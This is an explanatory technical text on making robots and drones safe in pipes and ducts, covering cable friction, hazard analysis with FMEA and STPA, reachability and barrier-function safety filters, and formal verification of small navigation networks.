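A robot that trails a cable for power or retrieval can jam some distance behind its own body. Each bend presses the cable against the wall, and the force needed to pull it grows as

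pull at the robot = pull at the far end × e^(μθ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction and θ the total angle of the bends in radians. With μ = 0.3, one right-angle bend multiplies the pull by 1.6 and four multiply it by 6.6. A robot may therefore enter a pipe easily and find itself unable to drag the cable round one more corner.

Rock and metal block radio signals, and a link that works in a straight tunnel can fail around a bend. In the mine, an operator sent one robot into a side tunnel, where it lost the signal and stopped because it could no longer receive commands. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes a legged robot in the final that lost its link after 600 seconds and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 messages about objects still unsent. The lost link may not have caused the fall, but it meant that those messages were lost. A robot's failure can also cut off other robots. When an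 overloaded fuse shut down a wheeled robot in the middle of a mine tunnel, the radio relay it carried stopped as well. The team then gave its relays their own batteries.

### When stopping or caution is the failure

Stopping a robot in a confined space can cause harm, whereas on a factory floor, cutting the power usually makes a robot safe. A drone must keep its propellers turning to stay up, so it can wait only as long as its battery lasts. A robot on a slope may need power to hold its position. One tracked robot at the power plant was climbing stairs when its motor controllers reset. The flippers supporting it went slack, and it tumbled down. It then kept turning the flippers because it had landed in a position its software had never encountered, and the operator had to shut it down remotely.

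A robot that stops in a passage may also block the only way out. In the final, a single corridor led from the starting area to the rest of the course, so a breakdown there could have held up every robot behind it. The way back can change during a mission. The organisers added a wall that closed the route behind one drone, so a rule such as retracing the outbound path would have failed even if the drone had recorded that path perfectly.

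Excess caution can also end a mission. After robots had jammed on debris, the CTU-CRAS-NORLAB team set stricter limits on the ground they could cross. Hardly any robot would then drive over anything that was not completely flat, so the operator spent most of the next run using a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and sends a robot straight ahead. This left the robots with less protection than before the change. A fallback controller in a narrow passage has to avoid both too little caution and too much, and has to do more than stop the robot.

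### Harm to people, to the plant and to the robot

How serious a failure is depends on who and what it can harm. At the power plant, one drone hit a beam, fell, and broke its landing legs. The rough landing damaged the insulation of a battery lead, and the battery short-circuited and caught fire. The building was empty, so the main loss was the drone. In the ventilation duct of an occupied hospital, the same accident could send smoke into the wards, and near leaking gas it could cause an explosion.

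For a jam, the ranking is almost reversed. The robot may be undamaged, but if it blocks a culvert, the road above could flood. The danger to people is mainly that someone crawls in to retrieve the robot, so the assessment should include the rescue plan. At a nuclear site, even a short retrieval can expose workers to radiation, so abandoning a working robot may be safer.

Changes that protect a robot can shift harm to its surroundings. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a fleet that included flying robots able to survive collisions. A drone with a protective cage can bump along a concrete tunnel safely, but the same contact might tear the lining of a duct or break a sensor cable, and a count of crashed drones would not include that damage.

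### A drone trained to fly through curved tubes

The bend is also the critical case in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit*, which appeared in December 2025. The policy flies a simulated drone with a front camera and two laser scanners, one at the front and one at the rear, each measuring the distance to the wall in a full ring around the drone. At every step it receives 37 numbers:

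- nine that summarise the laser distances, such as the difference between left and right
- fifteen for orientation, speed, position and progress along the tube
- five for the direction and distance of the tube's centre ahead, if the camera can see it
- five for the last direction in which the centre was visible, and how long ago
- three for the nearest wall, whether the drone is inside the tube, and progress through the run.

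The policy chooses among 36 actions, which combine nine directions with four speeds. All nine directions point forward within the camera's view, so the drone cannot back out of a dead end.

The researchers trained the policy on a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty, which began with nearly straight tubes. The success rate had to pass 85% before training moved on to moderately curved tubes, and 80% before it moved on to strongly curved ones. The researchers kept these thresholds modest so that training would not stall. For each run, the simulator blended two curves in random proportions to keep the drone from memorizing a single tube.

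At a turn, the centre of the tube first slides towards the edge of the camera image, which gives the drone time to start turning. Once the centre disappears, the drone can follow the last remembered direction. When that memory expires, the drone has only the laser distances. The rear scanner then becomes more useful, because the tail tends to swing towards the outer wall. The reward formula therefore lowers the weight on front symmetry from 0.6 in a straight tube to 0.36 in a tight turn, and raises the weight on rear symmetry from 0.4 to 0.56.

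The rest of the reward could favour a policy that delays the drone's arrival at the end of the tube. Arriving earns 10 points and leaving the tube loses 10, but a well-aligned drone can earn up to 2.7 points at every step, and four steps at that rate are worth more than arriving. This delay did not occur in the final tests, where every run ended with the drone either arriving or leaving the tube.

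Those tests compared the policy with Pure Pursuit, a standard method that steers towards a point a short way ahead on a known path. Each controller made 100 runs at each level:

| Tubes | Learned policy arrived | Pure Pursuit arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 84% | 66% |
| Moderately curved | 71% | 34% |
| Strongly curved | 87% | 73% |

In the remaining runs, the drone left the tube. This happened in 13% to 29% of the policy's runs and should be counted as a collision, because a real tube has solid walls. Both controllers did better in strongly curved tubes than in moderately curved ones, which suggests that the levels do not measure difficulty well. During training, the policy's success rate on the hardest level settled at only 75% to 80%.

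The paper claims that the policy relies only on local observations, while Pure Pursuit has the exact centreline of the tube. The policy's inputs weaken this claim because they include progress along the tube, measured from −1 at the start to 1 at the end. Calculating progress requires the tube's total length, which nobody knows for an unexplored tube. A real drone would also have to estimate how far it had flown, and such estimates drift in featureless surroundings like these.

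The position input, which is scaled by the tube's radius, is easier to replace. In a round tube of known radius, a drone can work out its sideways and vertical position from its distances to the walls. Martin and colleagues trained a network with 63 neurons to do this from nine small range sensors, two velocities and two tilt angles. In a 35 cm duct, 90% of its sideways errors lay between 13 mm on one side and 6 mm on the other. But they collected the training data in a straight, one-metre section with the drone pointing along it, so the result is weak evidence of the network's accuracy in a bend.

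The camera input has a similar problem. The simulator gives the exact direction of the tube's centre whenever it is in view, and even the final demonstration took this direction from the stored centreline. A real camera would have to find the centre in a dark tube with reflections and motion blur. The policy does not receive the shape of the tube ahead, so its task is harder than following a known path. But it does receive exact measurements derived from that shape, where a real robot would have only uncertain estimates.

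The simulation also leaves out the airflow near walls, so the success rates are for a drone with perfect position information in still air. Repeating the tests with noisy position inputs, and without the progress input, would show how much the policy depends on them. The comparison with Pure Pursuit is weak evidence of the policy's strength, because Pure Pursuit left the tube in 66 of 100 runs despite having the exact centreline and was probably poorly tuned. The results are also harder to check because another part of the paper describes a network with 84 inputs and continuous actions, instead of 37 inputs and 36 discrete actions.

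### Finding hazards systematically

Engineers can use a list of past failures to recognise problems, but not to show that they have considered every hazard of a new robot. Two established methods make the search for hazards more systematic. Suppose engineers want to send a drone like Martin's, steered by a learned policy, round a right-angle bend in an office ventilation duct.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the robot part by part. For each part, the engineers ask how it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. A few rows for the bend might look like this:

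| Part | Failure at the bend | Effect | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward range sensor | Dust makes it read too short | Drone hovers before the bend until its battery runs out | Compare with neighbouring sensors |
| Position estimator | Wrong sideways position as the drone turns | Drone drifts into the outer wall | Compare with a geometric calculation |
| Radio | Signal lost behind the corner | Operator cannot redirect the drone | Regular test message stops arriving |
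| Motor | Loses thrust | Drone falls and blocks the duct | Motor speed drops |
| Policy | Starts the turn too late | Drone hits the outer wall | No fault signal |

Engineers often score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to decide which failures to address first. This can give a serious failure the same priority as a minor one. For example, a fire with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40 points, as does a scratched duct with scores of 2, 5 and 4. Scoring severity separately for people, plant and robot keeps the fire from being ranked with minor damage.

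The last row of the table shows where FMEA fits learned control badly. The policy computes exactly what its weights specify, so it has not broken. The engineers can write "starts the turn too late" in the table, but FMEA gives them little help in finding the conditions that would cause it.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with how a system is controlled rather than with broken parts. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured person, a blocked duct or a lost drone. They then identify hazards, the conditions that could lead to these losses. Two hazards at the bend are that the drone is too close to a wall to recover and that it has too little battery left to get out.

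Next, they draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands and what information comes back. Here, the operator sends goals to the policy, the policy sends movements to the flight controller, and the flight controller drives the motors. Range readings return through the position estimator to the policy, and pictures return by radio to the operator. The engineers then ask four questions about each command. For the command to turn left, the answers could be:

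- If the policy does not give it, the drone flies into the outer wall.
- If the policy gives it where there is no bend, perhaps because a side opening produces similar readings, the drone enters a branch it may not fit through.
- If the policy gives it too early, the drone clips the inner corner, and if too late, it hits the outer wall.
- If the policy stops turning too soon, the drone leaves the bend at an angle, and if it turns for too long, it ends up facing the side wall.

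The last step is to work out why each failure could happen. The policy might turn the drone late because its training left out disturbed air, or because the position estimator learned only from straight ducts. Engineers can use each explanation to set a requirement, such as that the estimator's training data include bends, with the drone at every angle it might take while turning.

STPA also covers failures in which every part works as intended. One of the contest robots drove back towards base whenever its operator had not set a new waypoint in the last 30 seconds. That rule makes sense for a robot that has lost its link, but this robot kept turning round while the link still worked, because commands took about 10 seconds to arrive and the operator was also looking after other robots. An analyst using FMEA could easily miss this problem, because neither the robot nor the radio had failed.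 An analyst using STPA would examine the command to return and consider what happens if the robot issues it while the operator still wants it to explore.

Neither method can show how often the policy will turn too late. Both rely on people to imagine the causes, and nobody can identify the causes inside a neural network by reading its weights. The analysis does give engineers a precise requirement, such as a minimum distance from the outer wall throughout the bend, which they can then try to prove or test.

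## What it means for the robot to be safe

Researchers call a robot "safe" in three senses. For a drone flying around a bend, this can mean that it does little harm on average, that it is unlikely to hit the outer wall, or that it cannot hit the wall as long as the air and the sensors stay within stated limits. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

### Average, probability and worst case

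Let C be the harm done in one run, and let F be the failure set, the states that count as harm, such as contact with a wall. The three claims are then

average: E[C] ≤ d

probability: P(the robot enters F during a run) ≤ δ

worst case: the robot never enters F, whatever the allowed disturbances do

The engineer chooses the limits d and δ. A disturbance is anything that moves the robot off course or makes its readings inaccurate, such as a gust, a slipping wheel or a range error.

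Two robots can do the same average harm but have different probabilities of doing harm. If one robot scratches the duct lining in every run, doing 1 unit of harm each time, and another starts a fire that does 1,000 units of harm in one run out of 1,000 and does no harm in the rest, both average 1 unit per run. The probability of harm in a run is 100% for the first robot and 0.1% for the second. A probability also needs a stated period, because a robot with a 1% chance of collision per run has a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 independent runs.

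Random trials can miss failures that a worst-case analysis finds. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, simulated a rover driving around obstacles in the dark, with a position error that could grow by 10 cm per second in each direction. From each starting state on a grid, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors. Many states that looked safe in these simulations could still lead to a collision if the errors took their worst allowed values. Drift or a badly mounted sensor can push the position estimate in the same direction for a whole run, which random errors rarely do.

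A worst-case claim applies only when conditions stay within the limits it assumes. Lin and colleagues proved that a camera-guided aircraft would stay on its runway if its estimation errors stayed within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors on test images. If errors outside those bounds occurred independently, about 47% of runs with 200 images would contain at least one, and the proof would not apply to those runs.

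### Training with a limit on average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning aims at the average claim. Instead of weighing collisions against progress in a single reward, as the Turtlebot's training did, it keeps harm separate:

maximise E[Σ γⁿ rₙ]  subject to  E[Σ γⁿ cₙ] ≤ d

Here rₙ is the reward at step n, cₙ is the cost (for example, 1 for a collision), and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest reward while keeping the average cost within the limit d.

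Suppose one duct in ten contains a bracket, and a policy hits every bracket but nothing else. Without discounting (γ = 1), its average cost is 0.1, so it meets a limit of 0.1 despite always hitting the bracket. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so if every collision happened at that step, the policy would meet a limit of 0.04.

*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the largest cost at any step of a run, averaged over runs. During training, a safety filter corrects dangerous actions, and the policy incurs a cost based on how dangerous its original action would have been. The limit is zero because the policy is meant to stay safe after engineers remove the filter. If costs are never negative, an average of exactly zero means that the probability of harm is zero. However, training only estimates the average from sample runs. Sun and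 colleagues claim zero violations "in expectation" and leave the formal link to individual runs for future work. Their filter's guarantee also assumes that at most one obstacle is close enough to be dangerous at any moment, but a robot in a duct usually has a wall on each side.

### States in which it is already too late

A collision can become unavoidable before the robot touches anything. An inevitable collision state is one from which every possible sequence of actions ends in a collision. The safe set contains the states from which the robot can avoid harm indefinitely if it acts correctly. Many papers on barrier functions use "safe set" more loosely, for any region where the engineer wants the robot to stay, even if no controller can keep it there.

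It may be impossible for a robot to avoid harm indefinitely if other things move. Passive safety is a weaker requirement, that the robot must not collide while it is moving. A robot can meet it by always keeping enough room to brake to a halt before it reaches anything. If a loose bracket falls on the robot after it has stopped, it has still met the requirement.

In a duct where nothing else moves, a wheeled robot that has stopped clear of the walls can avoid collisions by staying still. A hovering drone also needs a place to land or enough charge to leave. Stopping can itself be a failure, as the contest robots showed.

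### How fast the robot may go

Passive safety sets a speed limit. If a robot moves at speed v and takes time t to react, it covers a distance v·t before it starts to brake. Braking at a constant rate a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The robot can stop in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

where D is the distance it can see ahead. The highest speed that satisfies this is

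v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot that can see one metre ahead can travel at up to about 1.6 m/s and still stop within that distance. At a bend where it can see only 0.3 metres, the limit is about 0.77 m/s. The table shows how the limit changes if dust on the floor halves the braking, or if the robot relies on a sensor as slow as the pipe vehicle's rotating sonar, which takes 4.5 seconds per turn.

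| Visible distance | Delay 0.2 s, braking 2 m/s² | Delay 0.2 s, braking 1 m/s² | Delay 4.5 s, braking 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s | 1.23 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.77 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

D has to be the distance from the robot's front edge at which it reliably detects even the least detectable obstacle it may meet, minus the range error. The ultrasound drone used readings out to 1.66 metres but detected thin poles only within 40 cm. With the delay and braking in the first column, a D of 1.66 metres would allow a speed of 2.2 metres per second, while 40 cm would allow only 0.93.

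### Treating unseen space as occupied

The speed limit allows for a wall just beyond the visible distance. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea in every direction. It treats all unseen space as an obstacle, then calculates the states from which the robot can avoid both the real obstacles and the unseen space. The robot's planner, which may be learned, chooses the actions until the robot reaches the edge of this safe set. A safe controller then takes over and steers it back. The safe set grows as the robot sees more free space.

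The guarantee holds only if the robot knows its own state exactly, its sensors work perfectly within their range, nothing else moves, and the robot starts in a region known to be clear. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that the safe set can be rather small early on, when the robot has seen little.

In a duct, this caution forces the robot to slow down at every bend. A robot with only a forward camera may reverse only through space it remembers seeing, and that memory is reliable only if its position estimate has not drifted and nothing has closed the route behind it. The robot must also treat a false reading from dust as an obstacle, and a narrow duct may leave no way around it. A vehicle that can neither stop nor reverse has no safe state in a duct with a dead end.

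A strict version of the rule would forbid the seven-beam Turtlebot from moving, because its beams detect free space only along seven thin lines, each narrower than the robot's body. Any movement therefore requires an assumption about what may stand between the beams.

### The value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating the safe set exactly. It starts from a margin l(s), which is positive when state s is free of harm and zero or negative when s is in the failure set F. For a robot in a duct, l can be the gap to the nearest wall. The value function V is the smallest margin that will occur from now until a final time T if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible:

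V(s, τ) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of the smallest l between τ and T

If V is zero or negative at a state, the disturbances can force the robot from there into F whatever it does. These states form the backward reachable tube, and the states outside it are safe up to time T. With no time limit, the states outside the tube form the safe set.

A robot driving straight at a wall makes a simple example. If it is at distance D with speed v and can brake at rate a without delay, its best action is to brake fully, so

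V = D − v²/(2a)

If the robot is half a metre from the wall and can brake at a = 2 m/s², then at 1 m/s it has V = 0.25 and can stop 25 cm short. At 1.5 m/s, V is −0.06 and a collision is inevitable. If a dusty floor can reduce the braking to 1 m/s², V drops to zero even at 1 m/s.

Most robots have no such formula, so a computer works backwards from the final time, where V = l, by solving

min{∂V/∂τ + H, l − V} = 0,  with H = max over actions, min over disturbances, of ∇V · f

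Here f is the rate at which the state changes, given the action and the disturbance, and ∇V is how V changes with the state. H is the best rate of change in V that the robot can guarantee through its motion. The term l − V keeps V from exceeding the present margin, because no later action can undo a collision. The safe controller takes the action that achieves H when the robot is at the edge of the safe set.

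The standard method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the grid needs a million points for a vehicle described by two coordinates and a heading, and 10²⁴ for a drone described by 12 numbers. Engineers can also use the same equation to verify a fixed policy by replacing the best action with the policy's action.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is non-negative on a safe set and restricts the robot's actions so that it stays there. An action is allowed if

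dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often simply k·h for some positive number k. Far from the edge of the set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the robot starts inside the set and every action satisfies the condition, it never leaves. A safety filter can use this rule during operation by replacing the policy's action with the nearest allowed one.

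For the robot approaching a wall, h = D − v²/(2a) is a barrier function. If the robot brakes at rate b, D shrinks at rate v while v²/(2a) shrinks at rate v·b/a, so the condition becomes

b ≥ a(1 − k·h/v)

If a = 2 m/s², k = 2 per second and the robot approaches the wall at 1 m/s, it need not brake at 75 cm from the wall, but it must brake at half strength at 50 cm and at full strength at 25 cm. The distance D alone would not work as a barrier function, because braking immediately changes the robot's speed but not its distance. A robot that approaches too fast may therefore have no allowed action left.

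Finding a valid h for a more complicated robot is hard. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple backup controller, such as one that brakes, and a small set of states in which that controller is known to keep the robot safe. A larger set then consists of every state from which the backup controller brings the robot into the small set within a fixed time while avoiding harm. The larger set may leave out some safe states, but this method avoids calculating V over the whole grid.

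### When the robot does not know its state

So far we have assumed that the robot knows its own state. With few sensors, it has only an observation o, which may be consistent with many states. An action is then safe only if it is safe in all of them. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) write this requirement as a barrier condition, under which there must be a single action that satisfies dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 in every state consistent with o.

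This is stricter than requiring a safe action in each state separately. Suppose the bracket, which juts out from either the left or the right, comes into view 30 cm ahead, just after a bend, while the robot is moving at 1 metre per second. The robot is moving too fast to stop, but it could steer past the bracket if it knew which side the bracket was on. The state with the bracket on the left and the state with it on the right are therefore both in the safe set. However, the sensor reads 30 cm in both, so the robot cannot tell them apart, and no single action is safe in both. Below 0.77 metres per second, stopping is safe in either state, so the robot has to slow down before the bend, when it cannot yet see the bracket.

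Checking every consistent state is usually too slow, so Dean and colleagues replace it with a single calculation at the estimated state ŝ. Split dh/dt into a part A that does not depend on the action u and a part B·u that does. If the estimation error is at most ε, the condition for a measurement-robust barrier function is

A(ŝ) + B(ŝ)·u + α(h(ŝ)) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ 0

L₁ is the sum of the fastest rates at which A and α(h) can change with the state, and L₂ is the fastest rate at which B can change. The subtracted term is therefore at least as large as any change the error could cause in the result. It grows with the size of the action, because a strong correction based on a wrong estimate can itself be dangerous.

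Cosner and colleagues simulated a two-wheeled Segway robot approaching a line it must not cross. The robot's position reading was off by 0.4 metres. With an ordinary barrier filter, the robot left the safe set after three seconds, but the measurement-robust version kept it inside.

### When the error is too large

Such a barrier function may not exist, for example when a drone flies in a narrow duct. An 18 cm drone in the middle of a 35 cm duct has 8.5 cm of clearance on each side. If the drone can set its sideways velocity directly, and each wall has its own barrier function equal to the gap, the robust condition limits the speed towards each wall to k(estimated gap − ε). If ε is 10 cm and the drone appears to be in the middle, it would have to move away from both walls at once. Once ε exceeds 8.5 cm, no action satisfies both conditions anywhere in the duct.

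A less suitable barrier function fails at smaller estimation errors. One example is h = c² − y², where c is the clearance and y the distance from the centre, with α(h) = k·h. Near the centre, an estimate with error ε does not show which side of the centre the drone is on, so the filter cannot rely on a push in either direction. The condition then has to hold with no sideways movement, which requires c² − ε² ≥ 2cε, or ε ≤ 0.41c, about 3.5 cm in this duct. Engineers can therefore gain more than half of the available error tolerance by choosing a different formula, without changing the drone or its sensors.

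Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, offer an alternative that does not require a known error bound. They tighten the barrier condition by an amount that depends on how strongly the action affects the barrier function h. If the robot's actions have no limits, a barrier function that meets the tightened condition exists whenever an ordinary one does. Small errors leave the robot inside the original safe set, while larger errors may let it into an enlarged one. In open space, the robot might then only pass closer to an obstacle than planned, but in a duct the enlarged set can extend into the wall unless the engineer has first shrunk the original set by at least as much.

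Tightening the condition further reduces performance. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a corridor, with a desired path that wove beyond both walls. Under the ordinary filter, the vehicle broke the safety limit with an error of only 0.1. With strong tightening and the same error, it stayed close to the centre instead of following the path. This would suit a robot that only has to get through a duct, but not one that has to approach the wall to inspect a weld.

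In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared several safety filters on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle. At the larger of two error levels, the ordinary filter allowed a collision in 17.7% of 1,000 runs. Three filters that add a safety term at the estimated state allowed collisions in 3.8% to 15.7%. A filter that required an action to be safe in every state consistent with the estimate allowed no collisions, but the drone failed to reach its goal in time in 2% of runs. In a simpler simulation, filters of this last kind often hesitated in front of the obstacle because the right direction to steer differed between the possible states.

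The researchers' filters avoid this hesitation by taking the worst case for the part A + α(h) but using the estimate to decide which way to steer. The robot had no collisions in simulation with either version. One version calculates the worst case at every step and can check whether its chosen action would have been safe in all the consistent states. The other uses a neural network instead, which is faster but has no formal guarantee. On a real four-legged robot, the ordinary filter led to collisions in three of ten trials and the learned filter in none. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers had added a sideways error of 15 cm. They set the filter's error bound to cover both errors, which would be harder in an unfamiliar duct.

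When a bracket in a duct leaves only one side open and the observation does not show which, the robot should hesitate, because a filter that picks a side may steer it into the bracket. Steering by the best estimate is reasonable in open space, where the robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

Dean and colleagues' method also assumes that each measurement contains enough information to determine the full state. It allows for errors in the robot's estimate of the state, but not for aliasing, where different states produce the same measurement. An engineer could make the error bound ε large enough to cover both positions of the bracket, but a suitable barrier function might then not exist.

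Even without aliasing, the error bound ε has to hold for every measurement, while machine learning usually aims for a low average error. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway that estimated its state from camera images after training on 800 labelled examples. They designed the filter for an error of up to 0.2. The Segway stayed safe in its test run, but its largest error was 0.201, just above the bound the guarantee depended on.

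### Barriers on range readings

A robot can avoid estimating its position if the barrier function uses range readings directly. Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates*, trained a neural network to compute such a function from the points where laser beams hit obstacles. At each step, the controller predicts the readings that each possible action would produce and rejects actions that reduce safety too quickly. This works without a map, and if an obstacle moves, the barrier moves with it. Long, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, instead trained a network while the robot was running to represent the distance to each obstacle. They mixed stored points with new ones so that the network would retain the shape of surfaces scanned earlier.

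Dawson and colleagues do not model sensor noise, and their learned function is valid only with high probability. They also assume that no obstacle has spikes thinner than the gap between neighbouring beams, which is a serious assumption for a robot with few sensors. The Turtlebot's beams are 30 degrees apart, so at distance r the gap between them is 2r·sin 15°, or about 0.52r. A table leg 4 cm thick is wider than that gap only within 7.7 cm of the sensor. If the sensor sits further than that behind the robot's front edge, the robot can hit the leg before any beam is certain to detect it. To detect the leg reliably at 30 cm, the robot would need beams no more than about 7.6 degrees apart, or 25 across its front half instead of seven.

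Such a barrier can also leave the robot stuck when every action that leads towards the goal is unsafe. Dawson and colleagues' controller then makes the robot explore at random along the obstacle's edge, keeping the barrier function roughly constant, until the robot is closer to the goal than before. A vehicle that nearly fills a pipe has no edge to follow, so it cannot get free this way.

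## Proving properties of the neural network

The Turtlebot's nine inputs can take infinitely many combinations of values, so test drives can't cover them all. But the network is small enough for a computer to check a whole range of inputs at once, and either prove that no input in the range leads to a forbidden action or find one that does.

### What engineers ask a solver

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P that describes a region of inputs, and a condition Q that describes a forbidden output. A program called a solver then looks for an input x that satisfies

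P(x) and Q(N(x))

If the solver finds a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that violates the desired property, it reports SAT, for "satisfiable", and the network lacks the property. If it proves that no counterexample exists, it reports UNSAT, and the property holds for every input in the region. A solver can also run out of time or memory, which leaves the question open.

A network with three neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a robot measures the distance a to the nearest obstacle ahead and the distance b to the wall on its left, both in metres. Two neurons process the readings and a third combines the results:

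h₁ = max(0, a + b − 0.4)

h₂ = max(0, b − 0.2)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1

The robot drives forward if y is above zero and turns otherwise. To check whether it ever drives forward with an obstacle within 20 cm, an engineer sets P to "a lies between 0 and 0.2, and b between 0.2 and 1" and Q to "y > 0".

### Splitting cases and propagating bounds

One method is to split the problem into cases, since max(0, z) always equals either z or 0. Here b is at least 0.2, so h₂ always equals b − 0.2 and needs no split. That leaves two cases for h₁:

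- If a + b is at least 0.4, then y = (a + b − 0.4) − (b − 0.2) − 0.1 = a − 0.3, which is at most −0.1.
- If a + b is less than 0.4, then h₁ = 0 and y = 0.1 − b, which is also at most −0.1.

The robot therefore never drives forward in this region, which proves the property. The same property fails for obstacles within 35 cm, where a − 0.3 can reach 0.05. The readings a = 0.35 and b = 0.5 are a counterexample, since they give h₁ = 0.45, h₂ = 0.3 and y = 0.05. Anyone can check a counterexample with one such calculation, without going through every case as a proof requires.

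Within each case the network is a linear formula, which computers handle well. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so the 32 neurons in the Turtlebot's two middle layers allow up to 4.3 billion.

The other method, bound propagation, avoids cases by calculating the range of each neuron from the ranges before it. In the example, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.8, so y is at most 0.8 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.7. This is true but useless, because it combines the largest h₁, which needs b = 1, with the smallest h₂, which needs b = 0.2. A better version keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Throughout the region, h₁ stays below the straight line 0.8(a + b − 0.4) + 0.16, and substituting this line gives

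y ≤ 0.8a − 0.2b − 0.06

The right-hand side is at most 0.06, which is much closer to the true maximum of −0.1 but still above zero. If the solver splits the range of b at 0.4 and repeats the calculation on each part, the bound falls to 0 in the lower part and −0.1 in the upper. Since driving forward requires y to be above zero, this completes the proof.

Modern solvers combine the two methods in an approach called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, stop wherever the bounds decide whether the property holds, and split the remaining cases on an input or a neuron. Bounds also show that many neurons, like h₂, are always on or always off, which removes most of the cases. But no known method is fast on every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test set that encodes 3-SAT, a standard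 hard problem in logic, as networks with a single middle layer. A solver that was always fast on such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

### Why range readings are easier than images

Splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving each input's range gives 512 pieces for a network with nine inputs, but more than 10⁹²⁴ for one that takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs. Solvers can split on neurons instead, but image networks usually have far more neurons too.

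Properties are also harder to state for images. "An obstacle within 18.5 cm ahead" is a range of values for one of the Turtlebot's inputs, but no simple range of pixel values describes such an obstacle, because its colour, shape and lighting can vary. Verifiers therefore usually check whether the network's output stays the same when every pixel of one particular image changes slightly. One benchmark in the competition, intended for indoor robots, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, so a proof on that scale is of little use for a drone that strays by several centimetres.

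Some researchers get around this with a second network that generates images from a few inputs, such as the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the scenery. They join it to the network under test, so the solver handles only those five inputs. In 2026 the best tools answered 20 of 21 queries of this kind. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a dusty lens if the generator cannot produce images taken through one.

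### The seven-beam robot study

Amir and colleagues applied this method to policies for a real robot in a study released in 2022 and published in 2023. They trained 260 policies with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Reinforce adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. PPO does too, but it uses a second network to predict rewards and limits how far each update can change the policy. The researchers used 16 neurons per layer instead of the 64 in an earlier design, because the smaller networks performed about as well and were quicker to verify.

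The verification covered six properties. Three concern collisions. The robot must not drive forward when one beam detects an obstacle within 18.5 cm and every other beam reads at least 20 cm. Each property applies this rule to a different beam, either the middle one, the one 30 degrees to its left, or the one 30 degrees to its right. The sensor sits at the centre of the robot, whose body takes up the first 13.5 cm, so a 5 cm forward step can use up all the remaining space. The other three properties concern loops. The robot must not alternate forever between right and left turns, and it must not turn in a full circle to the left or to the right when it has a way out.

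A loop query has to follow the policy over several steps, and successive readings must be consistent because obstacles do not disappear between steps. The researchers handled this with what they call a sliding window, making each turn 30 degrees, the same as the angle between beams. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings carry over and only one is new. In a full circle of 12 turns, the robot takes 84 range readings but measures only 12 directions, which leaves the solver far less to search. A forward step, however, changes every reading in a way that depends on the surroundings. Following the robot beyond a forward step would require a model of its motion and of the walls, so none of the queries does this.

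Six properties and 780 policies make 4,680 queries. The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm violated each property.

| Property violated | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Endless right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
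| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Despite their high success rates in training, 752 policies violated a collision property: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. When the researchers also counted loops, 778 policies failed, and the two that passed were trained with PPO. However, PPO policies got stuck in right and left turns more often than Reinforce policies.

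The solver, Marabou, usually answered the collision queries within seconds and the two-step loop queries within minutes. The 12-step queries usually took hours because each contains 12 copies of the network, or 384 neurons instead of 32. About 450 of these queries (29%) reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, so the figures for full circles are minimum counts.

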